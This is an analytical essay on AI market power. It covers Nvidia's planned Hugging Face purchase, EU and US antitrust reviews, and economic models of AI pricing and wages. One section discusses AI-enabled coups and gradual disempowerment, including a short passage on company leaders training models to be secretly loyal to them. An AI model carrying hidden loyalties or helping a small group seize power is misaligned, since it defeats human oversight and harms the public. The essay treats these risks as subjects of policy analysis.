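Hugging Face is a website where developers share open-weight models and the data used to train them. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The site hosts more than 3 million models, and more than 18 million developers use it. Its annual revenue is about $150 million, so the price is roughly 86 times sales.

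Nvidia would own all of Hugging Face, so control is not in doubt as it is with the cloud partnerships. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. As of October 29, the department had not announced a challenge or a second request, the formal demand for documents that begins a deeper merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

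Anyone can copy most existing models to another site, and many developers already have, so Nvidia couldn't easily take them away. A subtler danger comes from the software Hugging Face also maintains, which developers use to run models on different chips. If new models worked on Nvidia's chips at release but on its competitor AMD's three months later, many customers would buy Nvidia's. Rivals could write their own versions of the software, but developers would have to find and trust them. Nvidia would also see early which models were becoming popular.

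The risk to Hugging Face's revenue would do little to discourage Nvidia from favoritism. If favoritism drove away half of Hugging Face's business, Nvidia would lose $75 million a year in sales, which it could replace by selling 2,500 more chips at $30,000 each. The developers are a stronger reason to expect restraint, because Nvidia is paying almost $13 billion for their community and they could leave.

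Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face's site open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. It says the purchase will strengthen open models against closed ones such as OpenAI's. This makes commercial sense, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and it can afford to spend far more on the site than Hugging Face could. But Nvidia could have funded open models without buying the main site where developers share them. It could also keep its promise to support AMD's chips and still support them poorly or late.

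The Justice Department's questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai, according to 鲍's Chinese report, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who agreed to buy its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. Such an offer would be more troubling than anything yet known about the Hugging Face deal, because customers who can't get enough chips elsewhere have little choice but to accept.

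Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired the start-up's top executives. The department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia did this instead of buying Groq to avoid a merger review. The deal resembles Microsoft's with Inflection, which the CMA treated as a merger. Stanciuc reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026) that France's separate investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July.

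### Why the Run:ai ruling matters

Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that European regulators are also looking at Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open. Ten civil society organizations have urged the regulators to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The groups fear that Europe would replace its dependence on a few model makers with dependence on one chip company.

The European Commission may not have the power to review the deal. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in sales within the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are well below that. A test based on sales often misses the purchase of a young AI company, whose value lies in its potential. Germany and Austria partly avoid this problem by also considering the purchase price.

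Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use their AI chips more efficiently, was also below the threshold when Nvidia tried to buy it in 2024. Italian law lets the country's competition authority require notification of some small deals, and the authority referred this one to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia still went to court, arguing that the deal should not have needed the Commission's approval. The ruling is due on December 16, 2026.

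The dispute follows a September 2024 ruling against the Commission in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina. The EU's highest court held that a country can't refer a merger to the Commission if its own law gives it no power to review that merger. Italy did have that power over the Run:ai deal, so the new ruling should show whether countries can use national call-in laws to refer mergers that the Commission couldn't otherwise review.

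If Nvidia loses, a single country with a suitable law could refer the Hugging Face purchase to the Commission. If Nvidia wins on broad grounds, the Commission would lose this route, and Europe would have to rely on national authorities or wait to see whether Nvidia abused its position after the purchase. The court could also find a fault specific to Italy's request, which would settle much less. The ruling should come before Nvidia completes the purchase, when regulators can still attach conditions or stop it. Afterwards, they would be trying to separate two companies that had already combined their software and staff.

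### Routes to customers and terms of supply

Some disputes concern access to people rather than computers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in February 2026 the European Commission said it intended to issue a similar order. In March, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto the service in Europe for a fee.

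Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes. If so, a fee that covers the extra cost is reasonable, but one far above that would work much like a ban. A start-up whose assistant works mainly inside WhatsApp has much more to lose than OpenAI, which can reach people through its own app.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. It claimed that Apple had given ChatGPT an exclusive place in the iPhone's software and had held Grok back in its app store rankings. Later that year, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case, which meant only that the claims could proceed. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini to power a new version of Siri. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had shut rivals out of the iPhone, though it doesn't help Grok.

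The chip designer Arm faces a complaint closer to the one about Amazon and its sellers. Arm licenses processor designs to other chip companies and has begun to compete with some of them in data centers. Bologa notes that news reports in May 2026 said the FTC was investigating whether Arm was using its control of those designs to gain an advantage. A chip company that has built its products around Arm's designs would need years to move to another supplier, so worse license terms could do it a lot of damage in the meantime. The FTC has not publicly accused Arm of anything.

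Model makers also restrict what customers may do with the answers they pay for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that bar customers from using their models to develop competing ones. The firms have a fair reason, since distillation lets a follower benefit from a leader's research without paying for it. But the ban also covers a business that wants to train a small model for its own work and later sell it. Switching suppliers doesn't help much when the main suppliers have similar terms.

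The FTC study makes these restrictions look less evenhanded. Ordinary customers could not train rival models on the answers they bought, yet at least one cloud company had access to its partner's output and planned to train rival models on it. A large investor could negotiate an exception that a start-up probably couldn't get. Followers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the restrictions, perhaps because the restrictions are hard to enforce, especially against companies in China. They may constrain American start-ups more, because a frontier firm can sue them or cut off their access.

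## Testing whether control of cognitive labor is different

The conduct examined so far concerns what one company sells to another or refuses to sell. A frontier firm could also gain power without doing anything to its customers or rivals, by using AI for work that would otherwise take many people. Several writers think this makes frontier AI a different problem from search or cloud computing. Their argument has five premises:

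1. AI can do paid mental work across most fields, or soon will.
2. Whoever controls enough of this AI can carry out large projects without the consent of many workers.
3. Governments and companies heed ordinary people partly because they need their work and the taxes on it.
4. Search engines, social networks and cloud computing left that need in place.
5. A few firms will control the AI that does the work.

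If premises 1 to 4 are true, AI weakens a check on power that earlier platforms did not. Premise 5 adds that the frontier firms gain much of what workers lose. Antitrust bears mainly on premise 5. If ten thousand companies each replaced their staff with AI, the staff would lose their leverage even if none of the companies had monopoly power.

Rose Hadshar makes most of this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people to lose influence little by little as machines do more of the work that economies, governments and cultures depend on, even if nobody is trying to take over.

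Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could perform any cognitive task that people can, the market for models would be the entire economy, and concentration would probably bring an unprecedented accumulation of power. They call this scenario speculative and cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07 percent a year to growth over a decade, in which case the structure of its market would hardly matter.

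### How much paid work AI can do

The most direct evidence for premise 1 comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

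Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $500 for a project, and trying an AI agent first costs $70, including the time to check its work. If the agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, the client would spend $557.50 on average, because the freelancer would nearly always have to do the job anyway. If it succeeded 41.3 percent of the time, the average would be $363.50. At these invented prices, trying AI first went from losing money to saving more than a quarter of the freelancer's fee in about a year.

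But the 41.3 percent figure applies only to these projects and can't be read as a share of all mental work. A freelance project usually comes with written instructions and ends with something the client can inspect, whereas much of an office job consists of deciding what to do, getting colleagues to agree, and being accountable if it goes wrong. The index also leaves out physical work. In one respect it understates what AI can do, because an agent gets no credit for a nearly finished project that a person could fix in an hour.

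Forecasts of when AI will do the rest depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would automate every occupation by 2116. Slow adoption may explain some of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, and neither date deserves much confidence.

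### Acting without workers' consent

Large undertakings have needed many people, who can refuse to do the work. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running an organization that size has to convince the staff that the work is acceptable, or at least not so bad that they quit, strike or go to the newspapers.

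These examples are weaker than they look, because most of those people did physical work. AI that only does mental work can't pour concrete or carry parcels. Officials, engineers and lawyers are a better example, since there are fewer of them but an organization can't easily do without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about dictatorships in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei writes that dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be.

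The most alarming version of premise 2 concerns military AI. 80,000 Hours describes how a company's leaders might train models to be secretly loyal to them, and how those loyalties could spread to later systems that the military uses. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though only basic ones that are easy to detect.

Small groups have seized power without any AI. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, and 10 carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. AI might therefore help a plotter more by replacing the soldiers who would have intervened than by adding new ones. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours accepts. A frontier firm would also first need its models built into weapons, and a large share of the chatbot market wouldn't give it that access.

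Current AI is a long way from making workers' consent unnecessary. An agent that completes 41.3 percent of projects leaves people to do the rest, and they can still refuse. If an organization needs ten separate projects to succeed and its AI has a 41.3 percent chance at each, all ten will succeed about once in 7,000 attempts. With a 99 percent chance at each, all ten would succeed about nine times in ten. Much of the shift in power might therefore come late, when AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do.

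### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that people keep institutions working in their interest. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and they also have influence because institutions can't run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that lacked it. Pay for labor has stayed at around 60 percent of the American economy for over a century.

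A government could come to depend much less on workers for tax revenue without getting any poorer. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government taxes all of it at 30 percent. It collects 30, of which 18 comes from workers. If automation cut workers' income to 20 and raised owners' income to 80, the government would still collect 30, but only 6 would come from workers. It would have much less financial reason to care whether they were healthy and well educated.

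Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population. Mowshowitz expects people to lose that leverage however governments distribute the wealth. Generous public payments could replace wages, but recipients would have no labor to withhold if the government cut the payments. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more tentative. He treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

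Under Premise 3, governments heed people "partly" for economic reasons, and it's hard to know how large that part is. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Many oil states are autocracies that need little tax revenue from their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So elections and courts can survive when a government has another source of money. Norway still needs its people to work, though, so it is only a partial test.

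Workers have some leverage now. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how striking American dockworkers asked for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks. They didn't get it, but won protections against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after nearly five months on strike. Both groups bargained while their employers still needed them. If that leverage is going to shrink, workers' best chance of protecting themselves is to use it early to win contracts and laws that will outlast it.

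### Market power and labor-replacing power compared

Labor-replacing power is the ability to get things done without many people's cooperation. A company can have either this power or market power without the other.

| Case | Market power | Labor-replacing power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search monopolist | High | Low | It needs staff, users and advertisers |
| An electricity monopolist | High | Low, because its customers own the machines | Regulators can control its prices |
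| A lab that keeps its best model for internal deployment | Possibly none | High, if the model can do most mental work | It has to pay for its computers |
| Four AI firms with 1 percent profit margins | Low | High | Rivals and thin profits |

Google's search monopoly supports premise 4. Google changed the news and how people find information, but it still needed thousands of engineers, and its advertisers needed customers with wages to spend. Governments also still needed their citizens' work to run the country.

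Electricity is a harder case for anyone who thinks AI is unprecedented. Nearly every business depends on it, and Korinek and Vipra expect that AI models may come to play a similar role. Electric motors also replaced a great deal of human muscle. But a power company that stopped selling electricity would have had little use for it, because the factories owned the motors, whereas a lab that stopped selling its model could still use it as a workforce.

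That also distinguishes the lab from a manufacturer that keeps its best machine for its own factory. A loom can only weave, and it needs an operator. A lab whose model could do most mental work could design drugs one year and trade shares the next without hiring many chemists or traders. If the model were excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else, the lab would be much more like the loom's owner. So the case for a new kind of power depends heavily on premise 1.

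Even this lab couldn't withdraw from markets altogether. If its computers cost $20 billion a year, it would have to earn that money from what its AI produced or raise it from investors. It could do either without selling access to the model.

Goldstein and Salib imagine the opposite problem, where the firms sell to everyone but hardly profit. The world economy grows by 10 percent a year, from about $110 trillion to $672 trillion by 2045. By then, four leading AI firms have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Because they compete fiercely with each other and with fast followers, they can charge little more than the cost of running their models. Their profit margins are around 1 percent, like a grocery chain's, so each earns $100 billion a year in profit.

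That is about what Apple or Google makes today, but the economy would be six times as large. Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might fall, because most of the gains would go to the firms' customers instead of their investors. They add that another company in the supply chain, such as a chip monopolist, might take those gains first. Yet they describe the four firms as "immensely powerful".

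They don't explain what this power would consist of. Presumably a firm that does 1.5 percent of the world's work could decide which jobs its AI refuses and what advice it gives, within the limits of what customers would tolerate. It could also put the AI to work for itself, but taking 1 percent of its capacity away from customers for a year would lose it $100 billion in sales. Its costs would stay about the same, so it would lose the whole year's profit. A week of this would cost only about $2 billion. Competition would therefore do more to prevent a long diversion than a brief abuse.

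Thin profits would also make governments less dependent on AI companies for revenue. 80,000 Hours worries that these companies could come to provide most of a government's revenue, and that the government would then serve them instead of its citizens. But a 25 percent tax on the four firms' combined profits would raise only $100 billion, a trivial sum in a $672 trillion economy. Governments would have to get most of their money from others, such as landowners or the businesses that buy AI labor. The AI firms would find it harder to win a government's loyalty through the taxes they pay, but displaced workers wouldn't get their leverage back.

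### Earlier technologies also replaced workers

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all replaced labor, and people found other work. If that happens again, employers and governments would still need people for new jobs, even if AI could do most of today's mental work, as premise 1 says. Premise 2 would then be false, and the need for people described in premise 3 would remain.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide which sum to do. AI increasingly does both. When a machine can learn a new job as quickly as a person, inventing new jobs doesn't help people much.

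This is a good reply about mental work, but 80,000 Hours estimates that knowledge workers make up only 20 to 30 percent of the world's labor force. If AI replaced every one of them, governments would still need farmers, builders and nurses, unless robots improved greatly too. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that tasks only people can do might become more valuable for a time. If architects' plans cost almost nothing but houses still took as many builders, a builders' strike could hold up far more projects than one could now.

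Still, knowledge workers include officials who could refuse to process an illegal order and engineers who could refuse to build a surveillance system. An organization might need many manual workers but no longer need the people best placed to object to its plans. That would be a smaller loss than the end of all human leverage, but it could happen much sooner.

The forecasts also assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, finds that several of them assume uninterrupted technological progress. An investment bust or a law could interrupt that progress. The interruption would give people time to adapt, but it wouldn't show that the forecasts' premises were wrong about the AI that eventually arrived.

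### Rivals and open-weight models spread the capability

Premise 5 is hard to defend if AI labor is easy to get. A firm can't control most of a country's cognitive labor if anyone there can rent similar AI from its competitors or download it. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong competition could give ordinary people access to increasingly smart models and so even out differences in ability.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index were uneven in November 2026. In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent, roughly half as much as Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21 percent. Anthropic's lead therefore came from one new model, and a rival might erase it with a new model of its own.

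Open-weight models spread ability more evenly than capacity. If a small business runs a model on one computer and a cloud company runs the same model on a million, their AI workers are equally good, but the cloud company has a million times as many. A project that needs a large workforce therefore depends on who owns the computers. Concentration in chips and cloud computing could keep premise 5 true even if the best model were free.

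Competition also doesn't refute premises 1 to 4, and it might speed up the outcome they describe. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI, because a company that insists on human oversight will be slower and more expensive. A monopolist with comfortable profits could afford to keep more of its staff. Breaking up a frontier firm might therefore spread control of AI more widely but also hasten the replacement of workers. Neo-Brandeisians who support competition for the sake of workers would have to decide which effect matters more.

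### No company is close to the necessary size

80,000 Hours itself notes that no company's revenue equals even 1 percent of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or 0.6 percent of the world's $110 trillion GDP. That share exaggerates Walmart's size, because its revenue includes the value of goods that other companies made, while GDP counts that value only once. Premise 5 seems less worrying if the firms in question are such a small part of the world economy.

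Current size is a poor guide to how large a fast-growing company will become. Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $50 billion is less than 0.05 percent of world output. If it doubled every year while the world economy grew by 3 percent, it would reach 1 percent in a little under five years. Companies rarely sustain that pace. But world output is large enough that each of the four firms in Goldstein and Salib's scenario would take in about 1.5 percent of it, so even a highly competitive future could include companies with more than twice Walmart's share of world output.

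The objection is stronger against the most extreme forecasts. 80,000 Hours considers whether one country or company could "outgrow the world" by growing faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. It says the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading. Half of world output is far more than any company produces today.

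Governments can also tax or regulate any frontier firm in their country, or seize its data centers. 80,000 Hours expects governments to want more control as AI grows more capable, and they might combine the leading projects into one. That would limit the firms' power but put the same AI workforce under a few officials, who might also prefer not to seek public consent. So the small size of today's companies is somewhat reassuring about a corporate takeover, but much less so about a political one.

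### A difference of degree

Neo-Brandeisians have always feared the political power of large companies, so they could fairly say that AI only adds to that power. Amodei's worries often sound like theirs. Fortune (2026) quotes him warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and comparing Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion with John D. Rockefeller's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which he calls AI companies themselves a risk, partly because they could use their products to "brainwash" their users. Critics have said similar things about newspaper owners and social networks.

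Amodei runs one of these companies, so his concern is an unusual admission, though it also makes Anthropic look responsible and has little effect on the company until somebody writes a rule. In February 2026, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, according to another Fortune report (2026). Yet in his essay he ranks AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other autocracies, an order Mowshowitz finds curious.

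The objection targets premise 4, which distinguishes AI from the older platforms. The objection is right about much of what people fear from AI companies. A frontier firm that lobbies legislators or slants the news has the same kind of power that an oil trust or a social network had, even if it has more.

Replacing labor is different because workers' leverage may not shrink in proportion to their number. A company that needs half as many engineers still has to bargain with those who remain, who may be harder to replace, while a company that needs none doesn't have to bargain with any. A difference of degree could therefore become a difference of kind as automation nears completion. The Remote Labor Index suggests that mental work was not close to full automation in November 2026, but a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is a good reason not to assume that it's far away.

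Most of the platform diagnosis holds however this dispute turns out. Nvidia's dominance in AI chips, Apple's control of its app store and a model maker's ability to cut off a competing app would be concerns even if AI never replaced a single worker. Prices and market shares are less reliable measures of control over cognitive labor, because prices can fall and shares can stay modest while a firm becomes less dependent on people. An official who accepted even part of the argument would also want to know how much computing power each frontier firm uses for its own work, and how many people have to agree before it can use that power for something new.

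## Working out what AI market power does to wages and prices

Replacing workers with AI changes what people earn and what they pay, whether or not it also gives a frontier firm political power. Antitrust agencies that follow the consumer welfare standard look mainly at what people pay, which is a reasonable simplification for most products. If one company controlled all the cement, builders and home buyers would pay more, but cement replaces few workers.

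Antitrust protects workers when employers agree not to hire each other's staff, or when a merger leaves fewer employers competing for the same people. But a frontier firm whose model replaces bookkeepers probably never employed them or sold them anything. The bookkeepers are outside the market an agency would examine, even though the model's price may matter more to them than to anyone else.

Economists have usually expected workers whom a machine could replace to benefit when a monopolist overcharges for it, because firms then replace fewer of them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that this can be wrong for AI. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to AI can be harmed again when its price rises.

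### An illustration with one task

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Athey and Scott Morton. An insurer pays people $40 an hour to process claims. An hour's worth of that work costs an AI supplier $4. Once most insurers use the AI, the former claims staff compete for other jobs and their wage falls to $25 an hour. Any insurer could then hire them back at that wage.

Competing suppliers would push the price of AI down to $4. A monopolist can charge just under $25, since above that price insurers would go back to hiring people.

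| Per hour of work, compared with before AI | Competing suppliers | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the work | $4 | Just under $25 |
| Buyers' gain | $36 | About $15 |
| Workers' loss | $15 | $15 |
| Supplier's profit | $0 | About $21 |

Buyers still save $15 under the monopolist, but only because wages fall. The AI costs them almost as much as hiring a person at the new wage. In both columns, gains exceed losses by about $21, which goes to buyers under competition and to the supplier under monopoly. If the supplier is foreign and takes its profit home, the country gains nothing overall, because workers lose as much as buyers save.

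The former claims staff are also buyers. Suppose that for every ten hours one of them works, she buys services that contain an hour of this kind of work. Before AI, she earned $400, spent $40 on those services and had $360 left. With competing suppliers, she earns $250, spends $4 and has $246 left. With a monopolist, she still earns $250 but spends $25 and has $225 left. Most of her loss comes from the lower wage, but the monopoly price adds $21 to it.

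### Athey and Scott Morton's model

Athey and Scott Morton describe a small country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. Only one of its two sectors can use AI, and that sector contains many firms selling slightly different products. Each firm decides whether to adopt AI. Those that do still need some skilled workers but no unskilled ones, so unskilled workers crowd into the other sector, which might be care work. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so the unskilled wage falls.

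Each firm saves money by adopting AI and ignores both the fall in wages elsewhere in the economy and the fees that leave the country, so it has no reason to hold back for the country's sake.

The supplier can charge a usage fee, which is a price for each unit of work, like a price per token. It can also charge an access fee, which is a fixed sum that a firm pays to use the AI at all, like an annual contract. Usage fees raise the cost of every unit, and firms pass that cost on to their customers. Access fees don't change the cost of a unit, but fewer firms can afford to stay in business, so customers have less choice. In the model, doubling fixed costs halves the number of firms if national income stays the same.

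Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula for the country's real income:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F+φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1+α/(σ−1))

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. W is real income, m is the cost of making one unit in the sector that uses AI, and Y is national income measured against prices in the other sector. Each firm pays a license fee F at home and an access fee φ to the AI supplier. α is the AI-using sector's share of spending, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its firms.

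Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, AI halves unit costs, and national income falls by 20 percent as fees go abroad. With no access fee, the country is about 7 percent better off. If the supplier adds an access fee as large as the license fee, and income falls no further, the country is about 10 percent worse off. A technology that halves costs can therefore leave a country poorer, but only if income falls substantially and the supplier takes a large fee.

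The assumption that AI is imported fits Canada or France better than the United States. Athey and Scott Morton think it is also a useful approximation for a country whose AI profits stay at home but don't spread through the economy. American shareholders would receive much of an American monopolist's profit, and the US government could tax it. So the same monopoly could make France poorer but mainly move money from customers to investors in the United States.

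### When a higher price hurts displaced workers again

Athey and Scott Morton call it "double harm" when displaced workers' real pay (what their wages can buy) falls even though AI is cheap, and then falls further when the supplier raises the price.

A slightly higher price for AI may raise displaced workers' pay a little, because the sector that uses AI shrinks and some of its skilled workers move to care work, which makes the unskilled workers already there more productive. But the higher price doesn't bring back the old jobs, since a firm using AI needs no unskilled workers, and it makes everything produced with AI more expensive.

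Suppose a higher AI fee raises a displaced worker's pay by 2 percent and the price of goods made with AI by 10 percent. If she was spending half her pay on those goods, she can now buy nearly 3 percent less than before. If she was spending a tenth, she can buy 1 percent more.

Double harm therefore occurs only if absorbing displaced workers sharply lowers pay in the sector that takes them in, the higher fee is still low enough for firms to keep using AI, and households spend a sizeable share of their income on what those firms make. A higher fee lowers real pay for both skilled and unskilled workers in that sector if they can easily do each other's jobs, but the displaced workers may gain if the two groups need each other, as a chef needs kitchen porters.

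The result is harder to get in a simpler version of the model, where both sectors sell at fixed world prices. It requires AI to replace mostly unskilled workers at first and then, as it gets cheaper, so many skilled workers that the sector again relies relatively heavily on unskilled labor. Double harm is therefore a real possibility, but not a general rule about AI monopolies.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* reports an estimate by Manning and Aguirre that 7.2 million American workers are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. Many other highly exposed workers could adapt well. Athey and Scott Morton's model roughly describes a payroll clerk who can find only worse-paid work, but not someone who moves to an equally good job.

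### The adoption frontier

A monopolist can't charge whatever it likes, because firms can go back to hiring people. The adoption frontier is the set of highest fees at which every firm still chooses AI. Athey and Scott Morton derive it as:

highest usage fee = c × (F/(F+φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

Here c is the cost of making a unit without AI, and s is the cost of the skilled labor that a firm using AI still needs for each unit. The other symbols mean the same as before.

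Wages affect the frontier through c. A firm deciding whether to keep its AI compares it with people whose pay has already fallen because other firms let them go, so the supplier can charge less as more firms adopt AI. In the claims example, the first insurer to consider AI would pay up to $40 an hour, but once the others have adopted it, none will pay more than $25.

The table uses the $25 wage, sets σ at 3 and ignores the remaining skilled labor.

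| Access fee | Highest usage fee |
|---|---|
| None | $25.00 |
| Equal to the license fee | $17.68 |
| Three times the license fee | $12.50 |

If a regulator capped only the usage fee, at $12.50, the supplier could charge an access fee three times the license fee, and firms would still adopt AI. Buyers would pay less for each unit but would have about a quarter as many firms to choose from. If the regulator banned access fees instead, the usage fee could return to $25. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a cap on one fee mostly moves profit to the other, and that effective regulation has to consider both.

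In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the monopolist typically charges both a usage fee and a fixed fee, because a large fixed fee drives customers out of business and shrinks the national income they depend on. In the usual textbook case, a monopolist with a fixed number of customers keeps its usage fee low and takes its profit through the fixed fee.

The frontier also complicates help for displaced workers. Suppose the government trains former claims staff as teaching assistants and hires them at $32 an hour. They gain $7 an hour, but their labor was the monopolist's only competition. Now that it is more expensive, the monopolist can raise its price to just under $32. With competing suppliers, the price would stay at $4. Athey and Scott Morton favor programs that find displaced workers productive jobs, and the risk of a price increase is a good reason to combine such programs with some limit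 on the supplier's power.

They also accept that cutting a monopolist's profits too far could weaken its incentive to invest. The $4 in the example covers only the cost of running the AI. A supplier that could never charge more would not recover its training costs, so the best price for society is probably somewhat above $4 and well below $25.

### How a socially minded monopolist would set its price

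OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to benefit humanity as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what a monopolist with that aim should charge. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Their rule is:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price, MC is marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. M is 1 for a company that wants only profit and 0 for one that charges exactly its marginal cost. A company's concern for buyers lowers M, and its concern about disrupting people's jobs raises it. If a unit costs $20 and ε is 3, a company with an M of 1 charges $30, and one with an M of 0.5 charges $24.

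Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations. They assume that AI can do each job for half what a person costs, and that 4 percent of workers leave an affected occupation each year.

| What the company values | Markup over cost at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total economic benefit | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare and stable jobs | 33% for AI replacing low-paid workers, 15% for high-paid | 20% |

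They conclude that a socially minded monopolist should price closer to marginal cost, except perhaps in the very short run, while workers are still adjusting. A monopolist sells too little AI, so lowering the price brings buyers large gains. Protecting low-paid jobs also helps poor households less than one might expect. The average American cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households earn no wages at all.

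In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a high AI price protects workers because they still compete with the AI and earn the same price for the same hour of work. If AI can do a $40 job at a cost of $20, a 32 percent markup puts the price at $26.40 for both, while a 15 percent markup puts it at $23. Double harm differs because Athey and Scott Morton's workers have already left the occupation, so a higher AI price does much less for their pay.

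Either model could be right about a particular job. A freelance translator who still competes with AI for customers would gain from a high AI price, but a claims processor whose department has closed probably wouldn't. Both papers still find that lower AI prices would benefit most people, and the translator's loss is a reason to help translators directly.

Lehr and Restrepo's advice is weaker where AI firms already compete. Prices there are close to cost, so a further cut helps buyers little, and concern for workers becomes the main reason to depart from the most profitable price. Because AI model prices have been falling so fast, the monopoly they describe is more a future risk than the state of the market in 2026.

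### Who pays for AI

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist who was the discussant for Athey and Scott Morton's paper, doubts that anyone can predict these effects without knowing how AI firms will make money. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Monetizing AI* (2025), she describes the fear of a "double whammy", where workers lose their jobs and a monopolist's prices take away the gains they should have had as consumers. She thinks this fear assumes that everyone will pay a monthly subscription whose price can keep rising.

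Tucker's counterexample comes from the Microsoft antitrust case of the late 1990s. People worried that Microsoft would charge companies like Disney heavily for a place in a browser menu of "channels", reducing competition among media producers. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead. If advertising also paid for AI, Tucker expects the effects to be more uneven and generally better. She acknowledged in October 2025 that nobody had yet worked out how to do this well.

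This is a fair warning about consumer chatbots, but it is a weaker reply to Athey and Scott Morton, whose AI supplier sells to businesses. An insurer is unlikely to process its claims with a model that shows advertisements. Tucker treats sales to businesses as a separate case, where the outcome depends on competition among AI suppliers and among their customers. She also sees little evidence so far of strong network effects or economies of scale, and notes that entry has been much easier than people predicted. These points give more reason to doubt that a monopoly will form than to doubt the predicted effects of one.

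### What the data can and can't test

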